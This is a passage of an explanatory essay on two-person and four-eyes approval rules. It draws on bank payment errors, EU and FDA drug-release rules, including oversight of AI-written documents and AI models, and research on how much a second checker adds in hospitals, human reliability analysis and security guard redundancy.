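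Bangladesh Bank first sued in a federal court in Manhattan in 2019 and later brought its case in the New York state courts. In January 2023 the judge refused to dismiss it, which means only that the allegations would support a claim if true. In 2024 an appeal court let the suit continue but threw out the claims of conversion (wrongly taking someone's property) and the case against four individuals, according to The Daily Star's *NY court allows BB's lawsuit over reserve heist to proceed*. The case was still going on in April 2026, ten years after the theft, when the New York Supreme Court (2026) issued an order on RCBC's request to keep some documents secret.

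A Dhaka court ordered the seizure of $81 million from RCBC, bdnews24.com reported in September 2025 (*Court orders seizure of $81mn from Philippines' RCBC*), but an order from Dhaka does not by itself move money that a bank holds in Manila. In the criminal investigation, the police missed the deadline for their report for the hundredth time on 25 November 2026, and the court gave them until 30 December.

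### Three approvers and one screen

In August 2020, Citibank, which administered a loan to the cosmetics company Revlon, meant to pass on a routine interest payment of $7.8 million to the lenders. It mistakenly repaid the loan as well, using $894 million of its own money, though the loan was not due until 2023, according to East & Partners' *Citi Wins Errant Revlon Wire Transfer Appeal* (2022).

Judge Jesse Furman, who tried the dispute over the money in New York, described what happened in his February 2021 judgment. Citibank required one person to enter the payment, a second to check it and a senior manager to approve it. The first two worked for a contractor in India, and the manager worked for Citibank in Delaware. For technical reasons, they had to record the whole loan as repaid in the loan software but send the principal to an internal account so that it stayed in the bank. To do that,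 the person entering the payment had to fill in the internal account in three fields. He filled in only one, and all three people believed that was enough.

The software warned that money was about to leave the bank. But the warning gave no amount, so it was consistent with the interest payment everyone expected. The manager approved the payment with a note that the principal was going to the internal account.

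Each approver looked at the transaction, unlike some of the crews at Minot, who did not look at the missiles. The three also had nobody to fear and no reason to hurry past a problem. Their approvals still added almost nothing, because all three read the same screen and misunderstood its fields in the same way. If the screen had plainly stated that $894 million would go to outside accounts, the second or third person could have caught the error with little understanding of the software. Attackers can deliberately mislead every approver in the same way by falsifying the screen, as they have done to people who sign transfers of digital assets.

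Citibank noticed the next day and asked for the money back. Some lenders returned it, but ten investment managers kept about $500 million. Furman ruled for them, partly because they had reason to think the payment was deliberate. The amount matched what Revlon owed to the cent, and he thought it would have been almost irrational to believe that such a sophisticated bank had made such a large mistake. Citibank's reputation for careful checking made the mistaken payment look intentional to the people who received it. An appeal court reversed the ruling in September 2022, and Law360's *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers* (2020) records that Citibank settled with all ten that December.

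In April 2024, Citigroup, the bank's parent company, meant to credit a client's account with $280 but credited it with $81 trillion, far more than everything the company owns. According to The Irish Times' *Citigroup erroneously credited client account with $81 trillion instead of $280* (2025), which carries the Financial Times's account, a payments employee and a second official assigned to check the transaction both missed the error and cleared it for processing at the start of the next business day. A third employee caught it 90 minutes after it posted, and Citigroup reversed it several hours later.

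No money left the bank, and Citigroup reported the incident to US regulators as a near miss, according to CBS News' *Citi mistakenly credits $81 trillion to customer account*. Two people approved an obviously wrong amount, which suggests that they weren't really reading it, though the published accounts don't explain why.

The Revlon payment also had three checkers, so the number of checkers doesn't explain why the third employee caught the 2024 error. That employee noticed a problem with the bank's account balances, which would have looked wrong whatever the payment screen showed. A radiation reading would have had the same kind of advantage over the schedule at Minot. Citigroup could also have made this check sooner, since the credit waited overnight before it posted. During those hours, software could have compared the new balances with the old ones and held the credit before anyone's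 account changed.

### What SWIFT now requires

SWIFT had long treated the security of a bank's own computers as the bank's responsibility. After the Bangladesh Bank theft, SWIFT set up the Customer Security Programme, which requires every institution on the network to meet a set of mandatory controls. Each institution must declare once a year whether it complies, and an independent assessor, who may come from the institution's own audit department, must support the declaration. Other banks can ask to see the declaration before they decide how far to trust a payment order.

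One of the mandatory controls requires an institution to give each operator only the access the job needs, and to separate duties that would be dangerous in combination, such as submitting a transaction and approving it. This makes maker-checker a condition of using the network rather than just good practice, and it matters most at banks where one clerk could previously do both jobs. On its own, though, it would not have stopped the thieves at Bangladesh Bank, because they could steal both of the logins it required.

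Other controls on the list deal more directly with what happened at Bangladesh Bank. Institutions must keep their SWIFT systems in a secure zone, apart from their ordinary computers and the internet. Operators must also log in with a second factor besides a password, such as a code from a small device they carry. A program that records keystrokes can capture a password, but it can't steal the device. If every approver has a separate device, two logins are much more likely to come from two people. But a clerk can still lend a colleague the device, and an intruder who controls the computer can wait for the approver to log in and then send orders through the open session.

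SWIFT also requires institutions to limit outgoing payments to their normal business, for instance by restricting the hours when the system will send them. The forged orders left Dhaka between 8:55 and 10:30 on the night before a weekend. A limit on hours would have blocked them regardless of whose credentials the thieves used, unless the thieves could change the limit from the same machine.

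## What does the signature that releases a batch of medicine certify?

An approver at a bank reads one record and decides within minutes, whereas a batch of medicine may take weeks to make, at several sites, before anyone decides whether to sell it. Inspecting finished tablets by eye reveals little, and most laboratory tests destroy the tablet, so the laboratory can test only a sample. Whoever releases the batch has to rely mainly on evidence that other people produced while it was being made.

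In the EU, a Qualified Person signs the release of each batch. The European Commission's *Annex 16* (2015) sets out the procedure as part of the EU's guidelines on good manufacturing practice (GMP), the standards factories follow so that every batch matches what the regulator approved. The Qualified Person must ensure that each batch complies with national law, GMP and the medicine's marketing authorisation, the licence that lays down how the company makes and tests it. The signature therefore certifies that the company made and checked the batch as it had promised, but not that the medicine itself is good. The company that holds the licence keeps ultimate responsibility for that.

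### One signature that rests on many others

Qualified Persons must personally ensure three things before they sign: that the manufacturer's licence permits the certification, that they have met any extra duties under national law, and that the certification goes into a register. Annex 16 lists 21 other things they must ensure but may delegate to trained staff or outside firms. For example, the records must be complete, the test results must meet the specification, and auditors must have visited the sites that made the active substance.

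The three tasks that the Qualified Person must do personally all concern the formalities of signing. Other people can do everything that affects the tablets themselves, although the Qualified Person stays responsible for it. Because they have to rely on the factory's quality system, the annex requires them to have continuing assurance that this reliance is well founded.

Suppose one company presses tablets in Spain and another packs them in Poland. A Qualified Person at each site confirms in writing that the site's work followed GMP and the agreement between the companies. The Qualified Person who certifies the finished batch may rely on the other's confirmation if everyone involved has agreed to a document that sets out who is responsible for what.

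The rules are stricter for medicines made outside the EU. Unless the EU has a recognition agreement with the exporting country, a laboratory inside the EU must test the batch again. It must identify the contents, measure at least the active substances and run the other tests in the marketing authorisation. Because this check does not depend on the foreign factory's paperwork, it can expose a factory that fabricates test results.

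Until a Qualified Person certifies a batch, it must stay at the factory or travel only under quarantine, and the company must have physical or electronic safeguards that keep it out of saleable stock. In the model certificate, the Qualified Person declares that every manufacturing stage complied fully with the EU's GMP requirements and, for a batch going to an EU country, with the marketing authorisation there. The register entry must remain available to inspectors for at least five years. If a batch proves defective, investigators can quickly find who signed for it.

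When something unexpected goes wrong during manufacture, the Qualified Person may still certify the batch if it meets its registered specifications, the company has investigated thoroughly and the effect on quality is negligible. A company with a late order has an interest in finding the effect negligible, so this is probably when a Qualified Person most needs to be able to refuse certification.

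The EU's 2001 directive on medicines for human use sets the Qualified Person's qualifications and legal duties. A Qualified Person normally needs a degree after at least four years' study in pharmacy, medicine, chemistry, biology or a related subject, and two years' practical experience with licensed manufacturers. Annex 16 adds that they must know in detail the steps they take responsibility for and be able to prove continuing training. Member states must enforce the duties through administrative measures or a professional code of conduct, and can suspend a Qualified Person once disciplinary proceedings begin. The signer therefore has a professional reputation to protect as well as a job. But the manufacturer pays them, and the directive allows a licence holder who has the qualifications to act as Qualified Person for their own business.

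The European Commission's 2023 proposal for a new directive on human medicines kept both the Qualified Person and the duty to certify every batch. For veterinary medicines, Mondaq's *A New Regulatory Landscape For Veterinary Manufacturers* explains that a directly applicable EU regulation has governed manufacture, including certification by a Qualified Person, since 16 July 2026. Requirements that guidance used to express as "should" are now binding law.

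The Qualified Person signs alone for a whole batch after the work is finished, usually relying only on other people's signatures. By contrast, a nuclear team watches the work as it happens, and a bank's checker approves one payment at a time. The batch waits in quarantine until the Qualified Person signs, which leaves time for a mistake to surface before any patient takes the medicine. However, the final signature is only as reliable as the evidence it is based on.

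### Valsartan and the test that nobody ran

In July 2018, European regulators began recalling valsartan, a common blood pressure medicine. Some of the active substance, made by the Chinese manufacturer Zhejiang Huahai, contained NDMA, a chemical that probably causes cancer in people. The company had changed its manufacturing process in 2012, and the new process could produce NDMA as a by-product.

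For years, nobody who tested the batches found the NDMA, because the specification did not include a test for it. The Qualified Persons who certified the tablets could truthfully state that the tablets had passed every required test. The second round of testing, inside the EU, can catch a factory that lies about its results. But it follows the list of tests in the marketing authorisation, so it missed the NDMA too, as would any further sign-off based on that list.

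Somebody could have caught the problem at two points. The first was when the manufacturing process changed. Annex 16 requires somebody to evaluate the effect of any manufacturing change, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) later faulted Zhejiang Huahai for failing to assess what its new process might add to the product. The second was in 2016, when a customer complained about an unexplained peak in a laboratory result. A chemist who investigated that peak might have discovered an impurity that wasn't on anyone's list.

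The danger to any one patient was small. FDA estimated in 2018 that if 8,000 people took the highest dose from recalled batches every day for four years, one extra cancer case might occur among them. The case still led regulators to revisit the rules. According to GMP Publishing's *EMA New Plans for the EU GMP Guide*, a revision of the EU's guidance on validating manufacturing processes, due in late 2026, follows up on recommendations about nitrosamines, the chemical family that includes NDMA.

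### Second people on the factory floor

American law gives the duty to a quality control unit rather than to a named professional such as the Qualified Person. Part 211 of title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations (21 CFR part 211) requires each manufacturer to have this unit, which has the authority to approve or reject ingredients, specifications and finished products. The unit must review the production records before the company releases a batch. Its staff need education, training or experience suited to the work, but the rules do not prescribe a degree.

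The American rules also require a second person to check the work itself. When one worker weighs out an ingredient, another must check that the quality unit has released it, that the weight matches the batch record and that the container has the right label. One person adds each ingredient to the batch and another verifies the addition. The batch record must identify who performed each significant step and who supervised or checked it.

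One person must also calculate the yield, and a second must verify the calculation independently. The yield can expose errors that the earlier checks missed. For example, 50 kilograms of powder should make 100,000 half-gram tablets. If five kilograms never went into the mixer, the batch will come out at about 90,000 tablets, even if two people signed that they saw all 50 kilograms go in. However, the yield would look normal if a worker had added the same weight of the wrong powder.

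A signature cannot show on its own whether the second person watched. Somebody who initials a whole page at the end of a shift leaves the same marks on paper as somebody who stood at the scales for every container. Inspectors who want to tell the difference have to look for other evidence, such as whether the checker was in the room at the recorded time. (Hospitals have a similar problem when two nurses check a drug dose.)

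### When a machine does the work

Many factories now weigh, mix and clean automatically. Under FDA's rule in 21 CFR 211.68(c), automated equipment can satisfy the requirement for one person to do a job and another to check it, as long as "one person checks that the equipment properly performed the operation" (Code of Federal Regulations, 2014). The equipment therefore replaces only the worker who does the job.

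FDA had read its rules this way since 1978, but manufacturers kept asking about it. In December 2007 the agency tried to write the interpretation into the regulations through a fast procedure, but had to withdraw that version after significant objections. It adopted the final rule in September 2008. In the Federal Register (2008), the US government's official journal, FDA answered 23 numbered comments on this part of the rule, many of them from people who wanted machines to do more.

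| Who does the work | Who checks it | FDA's position in 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| A person | Another person | Allowed |
| A machine | A person | Allowed |
| A person | Only a machine | Refused |
| A machine | Only a machine | Refused |
| A machine | Nobody, because earlier tests showed that it works | Refused |

The strongest objection concerned validation, the testing that shows in advance that a system reliably does its job. One commenter argued that validated software was itself an independent check, and a more reliable one than a person watching at the time. FDA agreed that validation was important but said it could not replace checking how the equipment actually performed. The agency had argued in 1995 that computers malfunction and that a malfunction could cause a serious production error or lose critical information. It thought no automated system could completely replace human oversight.

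Another commenter described a system that scans bar codes to confirm that a worker has picked the right ingredient. FDA accepted that a machine might verify a person's work, but still refused to let manufacturers rely on the machine alone. This looks hard to defend for bar codes, since a scanner, unlike a person, does not get bored. FDA's replies cite no measurements of how often people catch machines' errors or machines catch people's. Its position was based more on a judgement about who should be responsible than on a finding about who checks better.

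FDA was more flexible about how closely the person had to check. It did not expect anyone to watch every ingredient being added or redo every calculation by hand, and it reworded the rule to make this clear. The manufacturer decides how often and how thoroughly to check, depending on the equipment and the level of automation. So under a rule that originally had a second person examine each container, one person can now supervise a machine that fills thousands. The machine may well make fewer mistakes than the worker it replaced, but the person no longer checks each container.

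Commenters also pointed out that on a fully automated line for liquid medicines, the operator cannot see whether the right amount of each ingredient went in and has to rely on what the same equipment reports. FDA replied that a person still had to verify the additions, but didn't explain how. Its answer on automatic cleaning was much better. It said the machine's own report would normally be a key part of the evidence, but not necessarily all of it, and that the manufacturer should find out how reliable the report is and check it periodically. The manufacturer could test whether the alarm works, monitor how much cleaning material each cycle uses, or analyse the rinse water separately, since residue would show that the equipment was still dirty even if the machine had reported success.

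The rule is weaker on separation of duties. The checker must be trained to judge the work but may also operate the machine. FDA does not count starting an automatic cleaning cycle as performing the cleaning, so one operator can choose the programme, press the button and later sign that the cycle worked. An operator who chose the wrong programme may well repeat the mistake when signing.

FDA took a different line on laboratories. It refused to extend the rule to laboratory records because a person who runs an automated test typically starts it, chooses the equipment and makes sure that it works properly. That person takes part in the test, so somebody else must review the records. The distinction seems to turn on how much the person contributes beyond pressing the button, and it isn't always an easy one to draw. (It comes up again when a person launches an AI agent and then approves what it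 proposes.)

### Specifications written by AI

The wording of 211.68(c) was unchanged in FindLaw's *Automatic, mechanical, and electronic equipment* (2025). The rule concerns equipment that performs production steps. In 2026 FDA dealt with a company that had used AI to write the documents those steps depend on.

In October 2025, FDA inspected Purolea Cosmetics Lab, a Michigan company that made homeopathic products, including remedies for shingles and genital herpes. It sent the company a warning letter dated 2 April 2026 (*Purolea Cosmetics Lab*, 2026). The company had told investigators that it used AI agents to create specifications, procedures and master production records, which are the templates for each batch's record. *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that FDA found the company had not reviewed these documents to ensure that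 they were accurate and complied with the rules. FDA cited this as a violation of 21 CFR 211.22(c), which makes the quality unit responsible for approving procedures and specifications.

According to DLA Piper's *FDA warning letter highlights risks of using AI in drug manufacturing* (2026), the letter was the first to cite a drug manufacturer for relying improperly on AI to meet its manufacturing duties. FDA told the company that an authorised member of the quality unit must review and approve whatever the AI produces. It did not forbid companies to draft documents with AI, and a lawyer Eglovitch interviewed thought the agency did not object to this.

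An unreviewed master record is dangerous because every later check depends on it. If the master record lists the wrong weight, one worker will weigh out the wrong amount, another will confirm that the amount matches the record, and the quality unit will find two signatures and no discrepancy. The error will recur in every batch until someone questions the master record.

The case also shows why an approver has to know the subject. Purolea had not validated its manufacturing process, and said it did not know about this requirement because the AI had not mentioned it. If the same people had reviewed the AI's documents, they would probably not have noticed what was missing. Not all of the company's failures came from using AI. Its facility had insects, dirt and leaves in it, and its quality unit had failed to ensure that anyone reviewed batch records before release. The company has since stopped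 making drugs there.

### The EU's draft rules on artificial intelligence

FDA wrote 211.68(c) for equipment that behaves the same way every time. The European Commission and PIC/S, a body through which national medicines inspectorates cooperate, are now drafting rules for software that learns from data. Their *Annex 22* would apply to AI models in critical uses, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity.

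The draft covers only models that stay fixed after training and always give the same output for the same input. This excludes large language models, the kind behind chatbots and most AI agents, and the draft states that companies should not use them for critical work. Companies may use them for less important tasks if qualified staff always take responsibility for checking that the output is suitable, which the draft calls having a human in the loop.

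For the models it does allow, the draft sets a standard that few two-person rules meet. A model must perform at least as well as the process it replaces, so the company has to measure that process if it hasn't already. If human inspectors catch 96 out of every 100 cracked vials, the model must catch at least 96.

The draft lets a company test a model less thoroughly if a person makes the final decision using the model's output, but the company must then write down the reviewer's responsibility, monitor how consistently they perform and keep records of the reviews. Depending on the risk, the reviewer may have to check every output. These requirements go further than 211.68(c), which requires the manufacturer to make sure that somebody checks the equipment but not to measure how well that person notices faults.

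A four-eyes rule also applies to the people who build the models. A model will score misleadingly well on test data it was trained on, so employees who have had access to that data should not help train the model. If a company is too small to separate the two groups, such an employee may work on the training only with a colleague who has not seen the data. The colleague can notice an obvious leak but may miss a subtle one.

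In *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* (Pharmaceutical Online), compliance consultant Sachin Bhandari gives an example of what individual reviews can miss. A client used an AI tool to rate the severity of manufacturing problems, and the client's quality team approved every rating. When the company compared several months of ratings, it found that one site had never received anything above medium. The tool had learned from a factory that made sterile products, but this site did packaging. When the tool did not find words it knew, such as "sterile", it rated the problem low or medium, though some of these problems should have been rated high.

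Each rating had looked plausible to the people who approved it. A second approver reading the same ratings one at a time would probably have agreed with the first. The company found the error only because it compared the sites, and it now requires a formal assessment before anyone uses the tool at a site whose data was not used to train it. This account comes from one consultant describing an unnamed client, but the same kind of error could happen at other companies.

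Annex 22 was still a draft on 4 November 2026, when Bhandari's article appeared. The public consultation ran from July to October 2025 and drew about 1,300 comments, and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) expected a final text by the end of 2026. The main dispute is over excluding large language models. Many respondents wanted rules based on the risk of each use instead of a ban on particular technologies, according to GMP Publishing's *European GMP Regulations*.

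EMA has not settled the matter. EMA's *Good manufacturing practice*, the programme for its workshop of 30 June and 1 July 2026, lists the questions it put to outside experts. EMA asked how much human oversight companies would still need if they added guardrails, which are automatic limits on what a model can do or output. It also asked whether, for some critical decisions, no combination of guardrails and oversight would be enough.

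## How many more errors does a second checker catch?

In 2008 the FDA insisted on human checkers but gave no figures for how many errors they catch. If two people each miss 5% of errors independently, the first will let through 500 of 10,000 errors and the second will catch 475 of those, leaving 25, or 0.25%.

Few pairs of checkers are likely to do this well, because people who share a schedule or a screen tend to miss the same errors, as happened at Minot and Citibank.

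### When the second person repeats the first

Engineers met this problem when they tried to estimate how often nuclear power plant operators make mistakes. Swain and Guttmann's *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (1980), a manual for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission also known as NUREG/CR-1278, gives the example of an operator who must reopen two valves after maintenance. The system works if either valve is open. If the operator forgets each valve once in 100 times and the two errors are independent, the system fails once in 10,000 times. But the valves are next to each other, and Swain and Guttmann assume that an operator who forgets one will certainly forget the other, so the system fails once in 100 times.

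Their method has five levels of dependence. At zero dependence, failing at one task has no effect on the next, and at complete dependence it guarantees another failure. Analysts choose a level by judging factors such as how closely related the tasks are and how near they are in place and time. They can use the same levels for two people. *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) gives the formulas from the handbook's 1983 edition. In the table, N is the second person's ordinary miss rate, and both people have a miss rate of 5%.

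| Dependence | Chance that the second person misses what the first missed | With N = 5% | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 5% | 0.25% |
| Low | (1 + 19N) / 20 | 9.75% | 0.49% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N) / 7 | 18.6% | 0.93% |
| High | (1 + N) / 2 | 52.5% | 2.6% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 5% |

In each formula between the extremes, it is as though the second person sometimes copies the first person's mistake and otherwise works independently. The share of copying is one in two at high dependence, one in seven at moderate dependence and one in twenty at low dependence.

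Even low dependence nearly doubles the number of errors that get past both people. At high dependence, replacing the second person with someone who misses only 1% of errors barely helps, cutting the joint miss rate from 2.63% to 2.53%. Keeping the original checker and reducing the dependence to moderate cuts it to 0.93%. An organisation whose signers depend heavily on each other will therefore gain much more by making them more independent than by training them.

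Two people can also miss the same errors without any contact, because some errors are harder to see than others. Suppose half of all errors are easy, and each person misses 1% of them, while the other half are hard, and each person misses 9%. Each person misses 5% overall, but both miss 0.41% of errors, instead of the 0.25% expected if their misses were independent. Keeping the two people apart doesn't fix this, though choosing people with different training might.

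The formulas give estimates rather than measurements, and Yang and Park point out that the weights (one in twenty, one in seven and one half) had no documented basis. The handbook recommended revising them as data became available, yet analysts have used them unchanged for more than forty years.

Yang and Park have begun to estimate dependence from experiments in which student operators started up a simulated reactor. In the eight pairs of actions they give as examples, the weight ranged from 20% to 100%. Each pair had only 12 to 16 trials and one or two joint failures, so these estimates are very rough. The same student performed both actions, so the experiment did not test a second person. Dependence was lower when the two actions were in different areas of the screen, which fits the idea that sharing a display leads to shared mistakes.

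An organisation could apply the same method to its own signers with a seeded test, which mixes deliberately faulty requests with real ones. Suppose it plants 400 faulty requests. The first signer misses 20, and the second misses 8 of those 20, or 40%. If the second signer misses 5% when working alone, the weight is (0.40 − 0.05) / (1 − 0.05), or about 37%. That lies between moderate and high dependence, though with only 20 cases the true weight could be much higher or lower.

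### Nurses checking nurses

Hospitals offer some of the best field evidence, because children's hospitals have double-checked medicines for decades and researchers can observe the checks. The most important distinction is between independent and primed checks. Suppose a child weighs 12 kilograms and is prescribed 15 milligrams per kilogram, so the correct dose is 180 milligrams. A nurse misreads the weight as 21 kilograms and gets 315. In a primed check, she tells her colleague that the dose is 21 times 15, and the colleague agrees that this makes 315. In an independent check, the colleague reads the chart and works out the dose before hearing the first nurse's answer. The colleague gets 180, so the two nurses see that one of them is wrong.

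Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, had observers watch 298 nurses at an Australian children's hospital give 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients. The observers recorded what kind of check took place. A reviewer who did not know the kind of check then compared the observations with patients' records to find errors.

Hospital policy required a double check for 3,563 of the doses, and nurses almost always followed it. They did a primed check for 3,296 of these doses and an independent check for only 36, or about 1%. For the remaining 231, they did an incomplete check or none.

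Where the rule required a check, the researchers found no significant link between double-checking and errors. The odds of an error were 11% lower with a double check, but the uncertainty ranged from 35% lower to 21% higher, so the study doesn't rule out a modest benefit from primed checks. It included only 36 independent checks, far too few to show whether they work.

The result was different for the 1,577 doses that did not require a second nurse. Nurses asked for a check anyway on 416 of them, and the odds of an error were 29% lower on those doses. The errors that did occur were also potentially less serious. Nurses who ask for a check may have a specific doubt that makes the colleague look harder, or they may be more careful to begin with. An observational study can't separate these explanations, because nobody assigned the checks at random.

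Earlier research is inconclusive. The review *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019) covers 13 studies, three of them randomised. The reviewers rated only three of the 13 as good quality. One of those found significantly fewer errors with double-checking, another found no link, and the third reported only how often staff followed the policy. None of the 13 studies investigated whether double-checking affected patient harm. Only three of the 13 explained whether and how they had distinguished independent checks from primed ones, so a study that found no benefit may have included checks in which the second nurse simply agreed with the first.

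*Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units*, however, reports a 30% lower risk of omitted doses when staff double-checked. Omitted doses may be easier for a second person to catch than other errors, because an unrecorded dose leaves a gap on the chart whatever the first nurse believes.

Staff may not know what a proper double check involves. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation of giving a patient an opioid, participants found or avoided a median of six out of eight errors and hazards, but carried out a median of only one of the seven items in the double check. Just under half checked the dosage, and fewer than 30% completed any one of the other items. Physicians were better at noticing a documented allergy, while nurses and healthcare assistants were better at checking expiry dates. A physician and a nurse might therefore catch more between them than two nurses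 would, though the simulation did not test this.

### Two people watching one machine

In a laboratory, researchers can assign people to work alone or with a partner, which was not possible in the hospital study. In Dietlind Cymek's *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), participants did several tasks at once, including cross-checking an automated system to catch its failures. Some worked alone and others had a partner. Cymek told some of those with partners that she would evaluate only the team's performance, and told the rest that they would receive feedback on their own performance.

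Participants who expected only a team result checked the automation less often and found 25% fewer failures than people working alone. Even when Cymek combined the two partners' results, the team did no better than one person working alone. Psychologists call this reduced effort on a shared task social loafing. Participants who expected individual feedback did about as well as people working alone, and their teams did better.

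If working with a partner lowers a person's detection rate by a quarter, then in a hypothetical case someone who would find 90% of failures alone finds only 67.5%. Two such people, even if they miss failures independently, find 89.4% between them, slightly fewer than one person working alone. On a harder task, where each would find 60% alone, each finds 45% with a partner and the two together find about 70%, so the pair keeps some of its advantage.

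The handbook's formulas for dependence raise the second person's miss rate and leave the first person's unchanged. Loafing can also raise the first person's miss rate, if they know that someone else will check. Adding a signature to an approval system can therefore make the existing signature less reliable.

Another experiment, *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring*, also found that people with a partner cross-checked less. They were more likely to miss unexpected failures. Expecting individual feedback reduced the effect.

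People can also miss more errors when their partner is a robot. The Psychologist describes a later experiment by Cymek and colleagues in which 42 students in Germany looked for defects in pictures of circuit boards. Talking Logistics' *"Social Loafing" in Human-Robot Teams* (2023) reports that, on five occasions when the researchers compared the groups, people who worked with a robot found an average of 3.3 defects and people who worked alone found 4.2. The robot group found 21% fewer, close to the 25% in the study of human partners.

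These tasks were short and had little at stake. An experienced operator might loaf less because a missed failure could kill people, or more because years of reliable automation have made failures seem unlikely. The experiments show that having two people watch a system doesn't guarantee better monitoring, and that people try harder when they expect someone to measure their individual work.

### Sagan's case against more guards

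After the 11 September 2001 attacks, the United States hurried to put more guards at its nuclear facilities. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that this could make the facilities less secure. Engineers often add spare components so that a system keeps working when one breaks, and Sagan gave three reasons why adding people in the same way can backfire.

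One way redundancy can backfire is the common-mode error, a single fault that disables every component at once. Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* gives the example of an aircraft. A second engine protects against the first one stopping, but each added engine is also one more that could catch fire and bring the plane down. A guard who works for the attackers is the equivalent of the fire. If one guard in 100 would do so, the chance of having at least one on the force is about 5% with five guards and 18% with twenty. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* cites a database in which guards were responsible for 41% of insider thefts at guarded non-nuclear facilities.

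This applies less to co-signers than to guards. A guard with a key may be able to do harm alone, so each new guard gives an attacker another opportunity. Requiring one more signature doesn't add that risk, because a co-signer can't complete an action alone. The risk returns if more people may sign but the number of required signatures stays the same, as with a quorum.

Sagan's next reason is shirking, in which people make less effort because they expect others to do the work. *Redundancy as a Design Principle and an Operating Principle* (Carroll, 2004) gives the example of two American fighter pilots who mistakenly shot down two American Black Hawk helicopters. The pilots were supposed to identify the helicopters independently. The second pilot could not get a clear view and said only that he saw two helicopters. Each pilot assumed that the other had identified them correctly. Similarly,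 an approval that means "I have seen this request" can mislead a colleague who reads it as "I have checked this request".

Finally, people may take more risks because they feel safer, which Sagan calls overcompensation. In *With safety and security, more can be less*, Norman (2004) gives the example of operators who become willing to run a machine past its first limit because it has a second limit detector. Someone who submits payments might likewise check them less carefully if they know a colleague has to approve them.

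Norman also mentions NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed, apparently because of upside-down switches, even though more than 100 people had taken part in reviews. He suspects the error got through partly because there were so many reviewers. He may be right, but the crash doesn't prove it, because a hundred diligent reviewers would also have missed the switches if they had all relied on the same faulty information.

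Much of the dispute over Sagan's argument concerns how strong these effects are. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, accepts that guards affect each other's performance but notes that nobody has published data on how much. In Sagan's model of shirking, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each added guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn thinks it more plausible that each added guard multiplies every guard's effectiveness by 0.85, or perhaps by 0.95. The table shows the whole force's effectiveness under each assumption, if guards fail independently and the force fails only when all of them do.

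| Guards | Sagan: subtract 15 points | Bunn: multiply by 0.85 | Bunn: multiply by 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

The second guard helps under all three assumptions, even Sagan's. The models first disagree about the third guard, who slightly weakens the force in Sagan's model and strengthens it in Bunn's. Bunn argues that their effectiveness is unlikely to fall to zero with only six guards, since many facilities around the world employ large forces. These numbers account only for shirking, so the second guard may add much less if guards also share a false belief or if one of them is helping the attackers.

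Bunn also gives reasons why more people can make each person more effective. Guards at some American power plants said they would probably run from an attack because they felt hopelessly outgunned, and a larger force might stand and fight. A small force may also have too few people to apply a two-person rule to its critical tasks. But an organisation that adds posts without hiring may exhaust its guards, and one that hires in a hurry may skimp on background checks.

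Other replies question whether guards resemble spare parts. According to Ghaffarzadegan, Apostolakis doubted that adding guards counts as redundancy, because a single guard can't necessarily do the whole job. Yellman thought Sagan had overemphasised the pitfalls.

Ghaffarzadegan tested the argument with a computer simulation, published in final form in 2008. With infiltration, adding guards raised security at first and then lowered it, because the number of guards outgrew the managers' capacity to control them. The decline disappeared when that capacity grew with the force. Neither shirking nor taking on more risky projects made security fall on its own, though shirking wasted effort and worsened the damage from infiltration. These results depend on curves that Ghaffarzadegan assumed. For instance, the model cuts each guard's effectiveness to 70% once the force is 20% larger than normal,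 and no data support that figure.

Bunn suggested collecting the missing data from exercises in which mock attackers try to break into a facility, though he recognised that defenders who know they are being tested may shirk less than usual. Thirteen years later, he said the exchange had made both men realise how little good empirical work there was on insider threats, according to a transcript from CISAC (2017), Sagan's research centre at Stanford.

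### When a second checker pays

Whether a second check is worth having depends on how many errors reach it, how many it catches and how long it takes. Westbrook and colleagues found that a double check took 6.4 minutes on average, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses. If an office handles 10,000 requests, 50 of them wrong, and the first checker misses 5% of the wrong ones, only 2.5 wrong requests will reach the second checker on average.

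Suppose also that a quick, primed check takes 6.4 minutes and has high dependence, while an independent check takes twice as long because the second person starts from the original documents. The office could give every request the same check, either quick or independent, or use the independent check only for the riskiest 1,000 requests, which in this example include half of the wrong ones.

| Design | Staff time | Wrong requests caught by the second checker | Time per wrong request caught |
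|---|---|---|---|
| Quick check of all 10,000 | 1,067 hours | 1.2 | 898 hours |
| Independent check of all 10,000 | 2,133 hours | 2.4 | 898 hours |
| Independent check of the riskiest 1,000 | 213 hours | 1.2 | 180 hours |

Checking everything independently catches twice as many errors as the quick check of everything but takes twice as long, so the time per error caught is the same. Checking only the riskiest tenth catches as many errors as the quick check of everything in a fifth of the time. None of these designs is worthwhile if a mistake takes an hour to fix. If a mistake costs millions, they all are, but the office would then have good reason to check everything independently.

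A selective rule works only if someone can tell in advance which requests are risky, and the person who wants a request approved should not be the one who judges its risk. Some hospital evidence supports being selective. *Medical error in neonatal units*, a survey of Italian units, found that double-checking the preparation of only high-alert drugs, those most likely to cause serious harm if misused, detected errors more effectively than double-checking every drug. The survey also quotes advice from the Institute for Safe Medication Practices to use independent double checks selectively, so that they do not turn into a ritual. A survey can't show that being selective caused the better detection, since the units may have differed in other ways.

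An organisation could use the time saved for some of the things that make a second check effective. The checker needs access to the original documents and enough time to reach a conclusion before seeing the first person's answer. The organisation also needs a way to record what each checker misses, such as regular tests with planted errors, because Cymek's participants did their share only when they expected individual feedback.

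## How does frequent approval turn into a reflex?

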